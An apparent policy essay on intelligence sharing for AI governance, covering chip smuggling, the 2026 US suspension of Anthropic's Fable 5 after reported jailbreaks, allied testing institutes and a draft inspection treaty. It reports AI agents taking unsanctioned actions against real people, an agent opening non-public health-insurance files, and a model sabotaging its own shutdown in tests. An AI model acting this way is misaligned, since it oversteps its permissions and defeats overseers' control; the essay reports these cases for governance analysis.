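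Malaysian ministers have said they will comply, and Johari asked for information in return. He said in November 2026 that he had not yet seen documents showing re-exports and wanted the United States to tell Malaysia who was buying the chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The request is reasonable, since Malaysia can't investigate buyers it can't identify. The United States had recently blacklisted three companies it described as Malaysian, but Malaysia said only two were. Checking the names with Malaysian officials beforehand could have caught such a mistake, though it might also have given the companies time to move their chips.

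The bureau also says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may restrict US imports from them or tighten their access to chips. This threat can persuade a reluctant government to act, but it also gives officials a reason not to investigate thoroughly, because any smuggling they uncover could count against their country. The bureau put Singapore on the list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion even though Singapore had prosecuted an alleged network that it found without American help. Washington could reduce this problem by promising not to penalise a country for cases it reports itself.

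### When Washington changes the rules

A partner is also less likely to take political risks for a control that Washington may soon relax. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly contained H200s, among other chips, and in January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200 to China. A Malaysian official who had spent 2025 persuading colleagues that H200s were too dangerous to let through would now have to explain why Malaysia should stop a reseller from supplying a chip that Nvidia could sell directly with Washington's permission.

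A fair answer is that a licence lets American officials choose the buyers and attach conditions, while a smuggler sells to anyone who pays. But that is a reason to enforce American licensing decisions, which Singapore has said it doesn't do, rather than to treat the chip itself as dangerous. Partners may also suspect that they are protecting an American company's sales. The November rule's exemption for American-owned companies could strengthen that suspicion, although the bureau can probably supervise those companies more easily than foreign ones.

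Rented computing power has caused a similar problem. The National Law Review reports that the bureau now considers renting advanced chips to Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023, although past enforcement had made it appear lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. Malaysian data centres that built their business on such rentals may therefore be penalised for contracts their lawyers had approved. Governments that want help against dangerous AI projects would do better to agree first on what is forbidden and keep that definition stable, even if individual licences change.

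### Projects that need few chips

These cases come from a trade in tens of thousands of chips, and their lessons apply less to smaller projects. At $50,000 each, 1,000 H100s would cost $50 million, about an eighth of the $390 million in transactions that Singaporean prosecutors cited early in their case. If the median estimate for 2024 is right, and governments had stopped 90% of the smuggled chips, the remaining 14,000 would still have been enough for 14 projects of 1,000 chips each.

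Arrests can also come too late to stop a training run. The false statements in the Aperia case allegedly began in November 2023, fifteen months before the arrests. Under the earlier assumptions, a project with 1,000 H100s needs nearly four months for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it had received its chips in the first shipment, it could have finished such a run long before the arrests, though a run ten times larger would have taken more than three years.

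A small project might also be able to rent its chips without triggering the new American control on data centres. The control applies once a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese and other restricted customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip capability. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A project using that many could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in roughly five months. The threshold spares small customers and data centres much paperwork, but it was set with large Chinese companies in mind and would miss a hidden project of this size.

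If researchers found a way to train general AI on modest hardware, even the fraud charge might be useless. Aperia's executives allegedly had to lie because American rules barred the buyers they were supplying. Someone who needed only a few hundred ordinary graphics cards could buy them under a real name and address without breaking any export rule, so police would have no false statement or missing permit to investigate. A colleague could still report the project, as someone reported the chip traders in Singapore, but the authorities would need a law against the work itself to act on the report.

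## Allied warnings about AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government received a warning about an AI model and used an export law to act within about a day. The model was American and already on sale, so nobody had to find it. Only the US had the power to act, although its allies faced the same danger. A British government body had also found weaknesses in the model, but the US order cut Britain off along with every other country.

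### From release to recall

The San Francisco company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. The same day, it gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so they could fix software flaws before attackers exploited them. A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards.

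Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, looked for a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's release. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that on 9 June Xander Davies, who leads the testers, wrote that they had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic disclosed the result in Fable 5's model card, its own technical description of the model, according to CNAS (2026).

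The table is based mainly on Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are in US Eastern Time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models; Davies describes the British finding |
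| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5.21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic has disabled both models for everyone |
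| 15–16 June | Talks in Washington end with the order still in force |
| 26 June | The department lets Mythos 5 return to selected American organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The order required Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out Americans too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

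It isn't clear exactly what the government demanded in return for lifting the order. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

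American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed its release to "certain trusted partners", which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the U.S. government.

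### What prompted the order

The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's warning had alarmed the Commerce Department. SiliconANGLE, which relayed the report, could not establish whether the British finding had played any part. The timing suggests that Amazon's warning was more likely to have prompted the order, which came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent and three days after the British finding became public. TNW (2026) quoted David Sacks, a White House adviser, as saying the jailbreak came from "a highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG". That description fits Amazon well, though it could also fit AISI. Officials who had read about the British tests may also have taken Amazon's warning more seriously.

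US officials had other reasons for concern. Axios reported that at least five more companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless.

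Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already exploiting the jailbreak Amazon had found, but could not say what the suspicion was based on (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it. The company was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the order.

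Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the finding was and how the company responded. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. Senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for cooperation and issued the order as a last resort. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the danger. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

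Anthropic's technical case is fairly strong. It said less capable models could find the same software faults. In one instance Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a fault, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, thought the response "way out of line" with its contents. However, Anthropic had given her the report, and it had a lot of money at stake because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The administration published no evidence of its own. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, even a small gap in the safeguards could be alarming, because the next person to probe it might get much more out of the model.

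A claim like Amazon's is much easier to check than Curveball's claim about laboratories that didn't exist, because anyone with the report and access to the model can repeat the test. American testers eventually examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Britain's testers already knew the model and could probably have given a second opinion within a day, but there is no public sign that Washington asked for one. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, outsiders could no longer repeat the test.

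### How the partners reacted

Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners". He also called the risks from such models a "shared challenge, not one confined to a single jurisdiction or company", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The Commission thus accepted that the models raised real security concerns but objected to an order that treated allies like everyone else.

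French politicians focused on dependence. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate, called the order a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons". Nolan reports that another MP, Al Carns, complained that British hospitals and researchers had lost a tool they were using, but SiliconANGLE attributes a similar complaint to Tugendhat.

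Downing Street spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that administration officials had indicated they were more likely to relax the order worldwide than to exempt one country. They did relax it worldwide for Fable 5.

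Britain had some reason to expect better treatment. *Europe 2031*, a scenario published just before the ban, described the United States granting access to AI in tiers, with Britain in the top tier because it belongs to the Five Eyes (New Statesman, 2026). In practice, membership made no visible difference, even though the ten days after the order included the run-up to the joint Five Eyes statement urging companies to prepare for advanced AI.

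The House of Lords discussed the order on 16 June. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a peer defending it by saying that the Americans had found security flaws and used the legislation available to them. He has a point, because export law was quick and the government feared foreign hackers. But export law was badly suited to a jailbreak, since the order as written would have shut out a British hospital while letting an American criminal keep using Fable 5.

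Another peer noted that AISI had found ways around the safeguards and Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay dangerous launches, and the minister answered that the existing regulators for each sector were best placed to handle the risks. Britain therefore had experts who could find the weakness, but it had no power comparable to that of the United States, which could stop the release based on a company's report.

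### Why the next warning may not come

Suppose British testers find a much more serious weakness in an American model next year. They can tell the company, which may think the problem minor. If they also tell the US government, it may ban foreigners from using the model, and British hospitals and banks would lose access. Other governments have withheld intelligence because they distrusted the recipient or feared complicity in a strike. Here, a friendly government might hesitate because a ban would hurt its own citizens.

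Silence would also be dangerous for Britain, since criminals could use the same weakness to attack its hospitals. British officials would probably still warn the company, and would warn Washington if they thought an attack was likely. They would be most tempted to stay silent in doubtful cases, where they might wait for more proof before telling anyone who could overreact. A second country's testers would be most useful in those cases.

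The older export-control groups offer no remedy because their no-undercut rule applies only to approvals. A member can refuse a sale without consulting anyone, even if the refusal hurts its allies. For AI models, governments would also need to commit to consulting partners before cutting off their access. About a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, which was enough time to phone British officials. If officials believed an attack was imminent, they could suspend access first and consult partners within two days, but let allied testers keep using the model to check the claim.

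Allies would also find it easier to agree if they measured severity in the same way. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. In Anthropic's current proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it:

- gives the user abilities that existing tools don't
- works for many kinds of attack
- takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack
- is easy for others to find or obtain

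If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these, because many other models could do the same work. The British finding might score higher on the second, since AISI was working towards a universal jailbreak. A government could use such scores to decide whether to ask for a repair, restrict some functions or suspend the model. Because the companies writing the scale also sell the models, allied governments should test it on old cases before relying on it.

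### What testing institutes exchange

Britain and the United States both have public bodies that test AI models. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on testing. That November, AISI announced that their institutes had since jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described working with both bodies to strengthen their models' safeguards. Whittaker calls these collaborations voluntary in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

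Testers in different countries can exchange test questions, methods, scores and reports of weaknesses. Most of what they share about particular unreleased models is not public. In the Lords, a peer asked for an assurance that AISI could work closely with its American counterparts. The minister replied only that the British government was in touch with the US government and watching the situation.

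Most of this is closer to exchanging product-safety results than to intelligence sharing. The company knows about the testing and gives the testers its model. A British service that intercepts a foreign laboratory's messages has to hide how it did so, while AISI mainly has to protect the company's secrets and keep attackers from learning about a weakness. The resulting restrictions may still resemble those on shared intelligence. If AISI needs the company's consent to show a result to CAISI, the company is in much the same position as an agency that supplies a report under originator control.

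Some exchanges come close to intelligence. If AISI told Washington that a foreign group was using a jailbreak against British banks, it would be reporting a third party's hostile activity. A report of an unrepaired weakness would also need to be protected like a government secret. However, neither institute is well placed to find a hidden AI project, because the project's sponsor will not submit the model for testing. Their testers could still help intelligence analysts judge what a suspected project might be able to do by comparing it with models the institutes have examined.

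A company can also withdraw its cooperation. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although comparable American organisations had received access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic had not explained its decision. TNW had not independently verified the report when it published *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

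The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it would be premature to conclude that American companies are abandoning British testers. But an ally can't rely on a test that a company may decline to allow. The Decoder reported that Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argued after the June order that Europe should secure access to models through contracts tied to investment in data centres. Such a contract could include access for government testers that continues during a suspension.

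AISI has also had to warn others about its own work. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute published a technical report, a method that reaches every ally without anyone asking for consent. Publication works well when the main lesson is how to prevent a repeat, but it would be a poor way to report a weakness that attackers could still use.

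### When a company knows first

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and did not tell the government until 10 September.

An intelligence agency would have had little chance of giving this warning. The portal's records might have shown that someone had opened the files, but OpenAI was best placed to establish that its agent had done it. The Five Eyes exchange wouldn't have helped much either, since its published terms don't cover an American company's domestic messages.

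Amazon likewise knew something in June that the government apparently did not. It had skilled researchers, access to Fable 5 and a chief executive who could reach the treasury secretary the same day. Amazon had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have simply wanted to harm the company. Another informant might be a direct competitor with an obvious reason to exaggerate. Governments that receive such warnings therefore need their own testers to repeat the result before they act on it.

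Companies tend to warn their home government first. Anthropic's promises to the United States after the June order include rapid notice of serious jailbreaks, safeguards for officials to test, and an early look at its reports on how people misuse its models. Anthropic hopes the arrangement will become a template for global coordination, but for now Australia or Britain may have to wait for Washington to pass a warning on. If American officials classify the warning, allies may receive a sanitised version of what the company could have told them directly.

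A simple rule would help in cases like the Medicare one. A company that finds its system has entered another country's computers could be required to tell that country and its own government at the same time, within perhaps three days. The notice would list the times of access, the accounts used and the files opened, so that local staff could look for further damage. It wouldn't need to reveal the model's weights or how the company trained it. Early notices would contain mistakes, and companies would need to be able to correct them.

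Companies would also need some confidence that reporting wouldn't get their products banned. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the June order could discourage AI developers from being open with the government. Australia could reduce that fear by treating a company that reports an intrusion within three days more leniently than one that waits until a journalist asks about it.

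## Giving intelligence to inspectors, from North Korea to a draft AI agreement

International inspectors can visit a suspected site if its government lets them in, whereas customs officers and licensing officials can act on a warning only when the goods or paperwork reach them. But inspectors don't run informants or intercept messages, so they often learn about hidden sites from governments that do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, received such intelligence about North Korea and Iran. Researchers have since drafted an agreement under which inspectors would receive intelligence about AI projects in much the same way.

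### North Korea refuses an inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's analysis of samples from the site suggested that North Korea had done this several times. If so, it probably had plutonium it hadn't declared, and it must have put the waste from making it somewhere.

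American satellites had photographed two sites that looked like nuclear waste stores, and North Korean workers appeared to have disguised them. In February 1993 the United States showed the pictures to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency in a closed meeting. The board asked for a special inspection, which can cover places a country has not declared. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced in March that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

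The board then reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, although China voted against it. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactor but postponed the question of the two sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. As Scher and colleagues note, the UN sanctions that followed did not stop the programme.

The sharing itself went well. The board had photographs from one government and chemical results from its own inspectors, and neither depended on the other. That was much better evidence than the reports from Curveball, whom the Americans couldn't question. But the board couldn't make North Korea open the sites, and the treaty let the country leave on three months' notice and keep everything it had built.

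### Iran and the documents it could not examine

From 2005, the United States and other governments gave the agency information that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead, including explosive tests and changes to a missile's nose cone. The governments let the agency's staff see some documents but not keep copies, and barred them from giving Iran copies of others. Iran called the material forged and complained that it couldn't properly answer documents it had not received.

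The suppliers had good reason to be careful, since a complete copy might have helped Iranian security officers work out which office a file had come from, and so who could have taken it. But Iran was also best placed to find any signs of forgery, such as a wrong signature or an office that never existed, and it couldn't point these out without seeing the pages.

The agency asked the suppliers to let it share more. More than ten governments had contributed by November 2011, when the agency set out its evidence in detail. In December 2015, ten years after the first documents arrived, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapons-related work before the end of 2003, and it reported no credible sign of such work after 2009. Even a one-year inquiry would be useless against an AI project that could train its model in two weeks.

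### How inspectors check what a government tells them

The IAEA checked the intelligence it received about Iran. Its staff compared the names, dates and technical details in one government's material with those in another's, with their own inspection records, and with publicly available satellite images and scientific papers. They interviewed members of the Khan network, which had supplied Iran as well as Libya. They also questioned Iran, which confirmed some of the facts but denied that they were related to weapons. Similar checks had quickly exposed the forged documents about Iraq and uranium from Niger.

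Comparing documents catches clumsy forgeries more easily than good ones. It also can't show whether ten governments have ten separate sources or are partly repeating one another. Physical evidence is harder to fake. Dust from a plutonium plant, for example, contains a chemical record that the host government can't easily alter.

A data centre may leave no such record. Its operators can erase the logs and move the model weights before inspectors arrive, leaving only ordinary servers. Inspectors would do better to have instruments in place before any forbidden AI work begins. The IAEA already does this at declared nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. But the agency can't install this equipment at sites it doesn't know about.

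### The draft agreement on AI

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement, from November 2025, defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building under monitoring. Scher and his co-authors admit that governments don't yet have the political will to agree to this.

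Under the draft, an undeclared building with 1,000 chips is a violation whatever the chips are doing. Inspectors therefore wouldn't have to tell a dangerous project's servers from a hospital's, which is difficult for customs officers. The disadvantage is that a university would also be in breach if it forgot to register its computers.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the declared building. Taiwan makes most of these chips and belongs to few treaties, but it already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States. The draft agreement would copy that arrangement. Production records could show inspectors that a declaration was incomplete, as chemical analysis did in North Korea. If factories had made 50,000 more chips than anyone had declared, inspectors would know that chips were missing, and intelligence could help find them.

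Under Article X of the draft, each government uses its own agencies to look for violations and chooses what to report to a central office called the Information Consolidation division. Governments promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, or to hide things from them. They also promise to protect people who report violations, and to offer them and their families asylum. The IAEA's rules contain no such protections for informants.

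No government would have to spy for the division. The paper argues that every country threatened by superintelligence already has enough reason to look for it. That is plausible for the United States and China, but less so for a small country whose main contribution would be its freight records. The draft also encourages but doesn't require members to help find projects in countries that haven't joined. If the disused smelter were in such a country, state C could withhold its port records without breaking the agreement.

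A bigger obstacle is that the inspectorate must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Suppose Dutch intelligence has an informant in a Chinese laboratory. If the Dutch tell the division what he said, Chinese officials will read it too. The draft requires the division to protect secrets and conceal informants' identities, and its notes mention originator control as a possible model, but they don't explain how this fits with a duty to withhold nothing.

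The Dutch would probably send a heavily sanitised report, or tell only the Americans. One solution would be to let a supplier bar a suspected country from seeing reports about itself. The United States and China might not accept that, since each would fear that the other was using secret reports to build a case against it.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

If a report looks convincing, a government can ask for a challenge inspection, which means a visit at short notice to a suspected site.

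1. A member, or the division's own analysis, presents credible information that someone is doing forbidden work.
2. An executive council considers it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to the inspection.
3. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
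4. The inspectors, whom both the host and the accuser have approved, report only what bears on the agreement.

A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit.

An inspection within 24 hours is fast by diplomatic standards, but it could still come too late at a large data centre. At the speeds the authors assume, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours. A site that was already a few hours into such a run when the council called for the inspection could finish before anyone entered. Guards at the gate might find a hard drive in a lorry, but the operators could still send the weights abroad over the network, because the text doesn't provide for cutting the site's connection. It would be sensible to add such a provision.

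### If a council member is the suspect

Because the council decides by consensus, the United States couldn't send inspectors to a suspicious building in China unless China agreed, and China would need American agreement to inspect one in Nevada. The draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. A refusal would look bad but wouldn't prove much, because a government might also refuse in order to protect a military site that had nothing to do with AI.

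Scher and colleagues modelled their council on the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members and can decide by vote. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council over China's objection, a step the draft's rules would not have allowed. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

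Washington and Beijing would be reluctant to accept that rule, since it could force either of them to open a secret data centre. They might accept a few inspections a year that the inspected country couldn't veto, but even that would be hard to negotiate. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

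The draft gives the two powers other ways to check on each other. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in person at the site. Each country would also run its own verification effort, using its intelligence agencies and the inspectors' records. These arrangements cover declared sites fairly well. If either country had an undeclared site, the other would have only its own intelligence and whatever pressure it could apply.

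### What happens after a refusal

Article XII describes that pressure. Members should normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its building. The member must publish a statement naming the target and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members agree not to treat such a measured action as aggression.

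The council reviews such an attack but doesn't have to approve it beforehand. So the United States would need China's agreement to inspect a Chinese data centre, but not to attack one. A strike on China would risk a nuclear war, and the paper says force should come only after diplomacy has failed. But the list of measures to try first doesn't mention an inspection. Adding one to the list would have little downside and might prevent a strike based on a mistake.

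The article could also make third countries more reluctant to share intelligence. Britain reportedly stopped supplying the positions of drug boats when American forces began sinking them. Under the draft, a British report about a laboratory would go to both Washington and Beijing, and either could use it to choose a target. Countries that joined the agreement would have accepted in advance that such attacks might happen, but other countries would not, and the legal doubts about bombing them in self-defence would remain.

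The draft agreement's rules on leaving were written with North Korea in mind. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips in that time. This is much stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a country that has just turned inspectors away may not hand over its chips either. The paper also mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. These would work without the departing country's cooperation, but a rival could also use them to switch off a hospital's computers in a trade dispute.

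### How much other proposals rely on intelligence

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives national intelligence a smaller role. It finds that intelligence can reveal the broad outline of another country's investment in chips and power, but considers it of limited use for learning what the chips are computing, which outsiders can't reliably see.

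They would rely instead on cooperation, in which a country proves that it is keeping the rules. In one of their schemes, data centres would install simple verification hardware that both sides had examined, and the two sides would build a shared data centre to check each other's records without revealing their contents. They think a few years of serious work could make rules on data centres verifiable, though such rules are not verifiable today.

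The surveys of methods described earlier fall in between. The table compares what each proposal would leave to intelligence agencies and what would need the host's cooperation.

| Proposal | Work for intelligence agencies | Work that needs cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Finding undeclared sites; checking the inspectors' findings | Constant monitoring of declared chips; visits within 24 hours |
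| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Seeing the scale of chip and power investment | Proving what the chips computed |
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | Satellite images, power use, customs and bank records | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) | A supporting role | Security features in chips, monitoring devices, and staff who report violations |

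These proposals concentrate on different problems, so they disagree less than the table may suggest. Hardware in a declared data centre can show that its chips followed the rules, but it can't reveal an undeclared one. Intelligence may find the undeclared data centre but probably won't show what happened inside. An agreement would need both, and would depend more on intelligence if its members trusted one another's declarations less.

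### Inspections can give away secrets

An inspector who checks whether a data centre broke the rules may also learn which military projects it serves, how often it breaks down and how a company trains its best models. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is a main reason arms control is rare, because the access that reassures one side also shows it the other's weaknesses. Missile silos are relatively easy to monitor because satellites can count them and they have no other use. Data centres are harder because forbidden and innocent work can go on in the same building, as with fermenters that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

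Daley thinks better technology could make agreement harder. A country that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see. The other side then has more doubts and demands more access, which makes the first country more afraid. AI would speed up this cycle, because software that can spot a forbidden training run in the records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. Future software might extract still more from records inspectors already stored.

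He suggests testing every monitoring method to see what it reveals beyond the answer to the agreed question, and giving the inspected country proof of what the inspectors kept. Harack and colleagues' shared data centre is one attempt at this. Daley calls it conjecture whether such methods would work against a hostile state, and some leakage seems unavoidable. Governments would have to decide whether the reassurance was worth the leakage, and might accept it for training runs they feared but not for every cluster of 17 chips.

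### Cheats may gain

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect China to sign and then cheat, while American courts would force American companies to comply. China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone else down. They point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. They conclude that the United States should keep its lead by denying technology to China and moving as fast as possible.

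The argument about Versailles also holds for North Korea. In both cases, other governments knew enough to act, so better intelligence alone would have changed little. The United States and China differ in openness. An American engineer who saw a forbidden training run could tell a journalist or a senator, but a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by doing so, even with the draft agreement's promise of asylum.

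Their argument that verification is impossible is weaker. They observe that the same model can write a legal brief and later help with a cyberattack, with nothing for an inspector to see. But under the draft, inspectors would count chips and check how much computation went into training, rather than judge how a model was being used. A large training run needs a building, a lot of power and thousands of chips.

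Their alternative would need much of the same intelligence. They want strict controls on chips, cloud services, software and people, but admit that enforcement is poor. They cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organisations seeking cloud access to restricted American chips. Someone would still have to detect those deals, without inspectors on the ground. Export controls would also do nothing about a dangerous project in the United States.

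The authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of their section on the current state of AI, which contains much of this argument. The section also describes tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It concludes that controlling the spread of such technology is "incredibly important". A reader who agrees may doubt that moving as quickly as possible is the safest response.

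### Planted evidence

A government could forge evidence to get inspectors into a rival's most secret data centre, or to justify an attack. The draft offers some protection. Because the United States and China would see every report, the accused could point out errors that the accuser had missed, which Iran could not do with papers it hadn't received. If the council sent inspectors, they could test the claim within a day or so, for example by checking whether a warehouse held the 5,000 hidden chips described in a report.

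A more careful forger could rent the warehouse through a front company, install a few dozen servers with real chips and then send an anonymous tip. Inspectors should be slow to blame the country where the warehouse stood, because they would have to trace serial numbers and payments to find out who really bought the servers. A visit that found nothing would help only if governments accepted the result, which the CIA failed to do with Iraq's laboratories.

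The division could also ask suppliers whether two reports came from one source, but American and Chinese agencies would have little reason to believe each other's answers.

### Projects too small to find

Inspections work best against large sites, which are the easiest to find. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that happened, inspectors would have to check hundreds of small sites, and the draft's 20 visits a year would be far too few.

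Better methods could quickly undermine the limit of 16 H100s, which is supposed to make small groups harmless because they would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would let 16 chips do in about 100 days what had taken two years, and inspectors would have no right to enter the room where the chips ran.

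Someone might go further and find a brain-like method that could train general AI on a few gaming computers. The draft would let officials restrict research on such methods, including brain-inspired AI, before anyone succeeded. They would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and protecting those who reported violations. Its authors estimate that hundreds of people are critical to today's most advanced work, so watching them might be feasible. But they concede that a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Those researchers might be people nobody had thought to watch, and inspectors could do little without a suspicious building to visit.

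### The US–China channel

The United States and China are far from agreeing to inspections, but they have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. At their first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency channel came up again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

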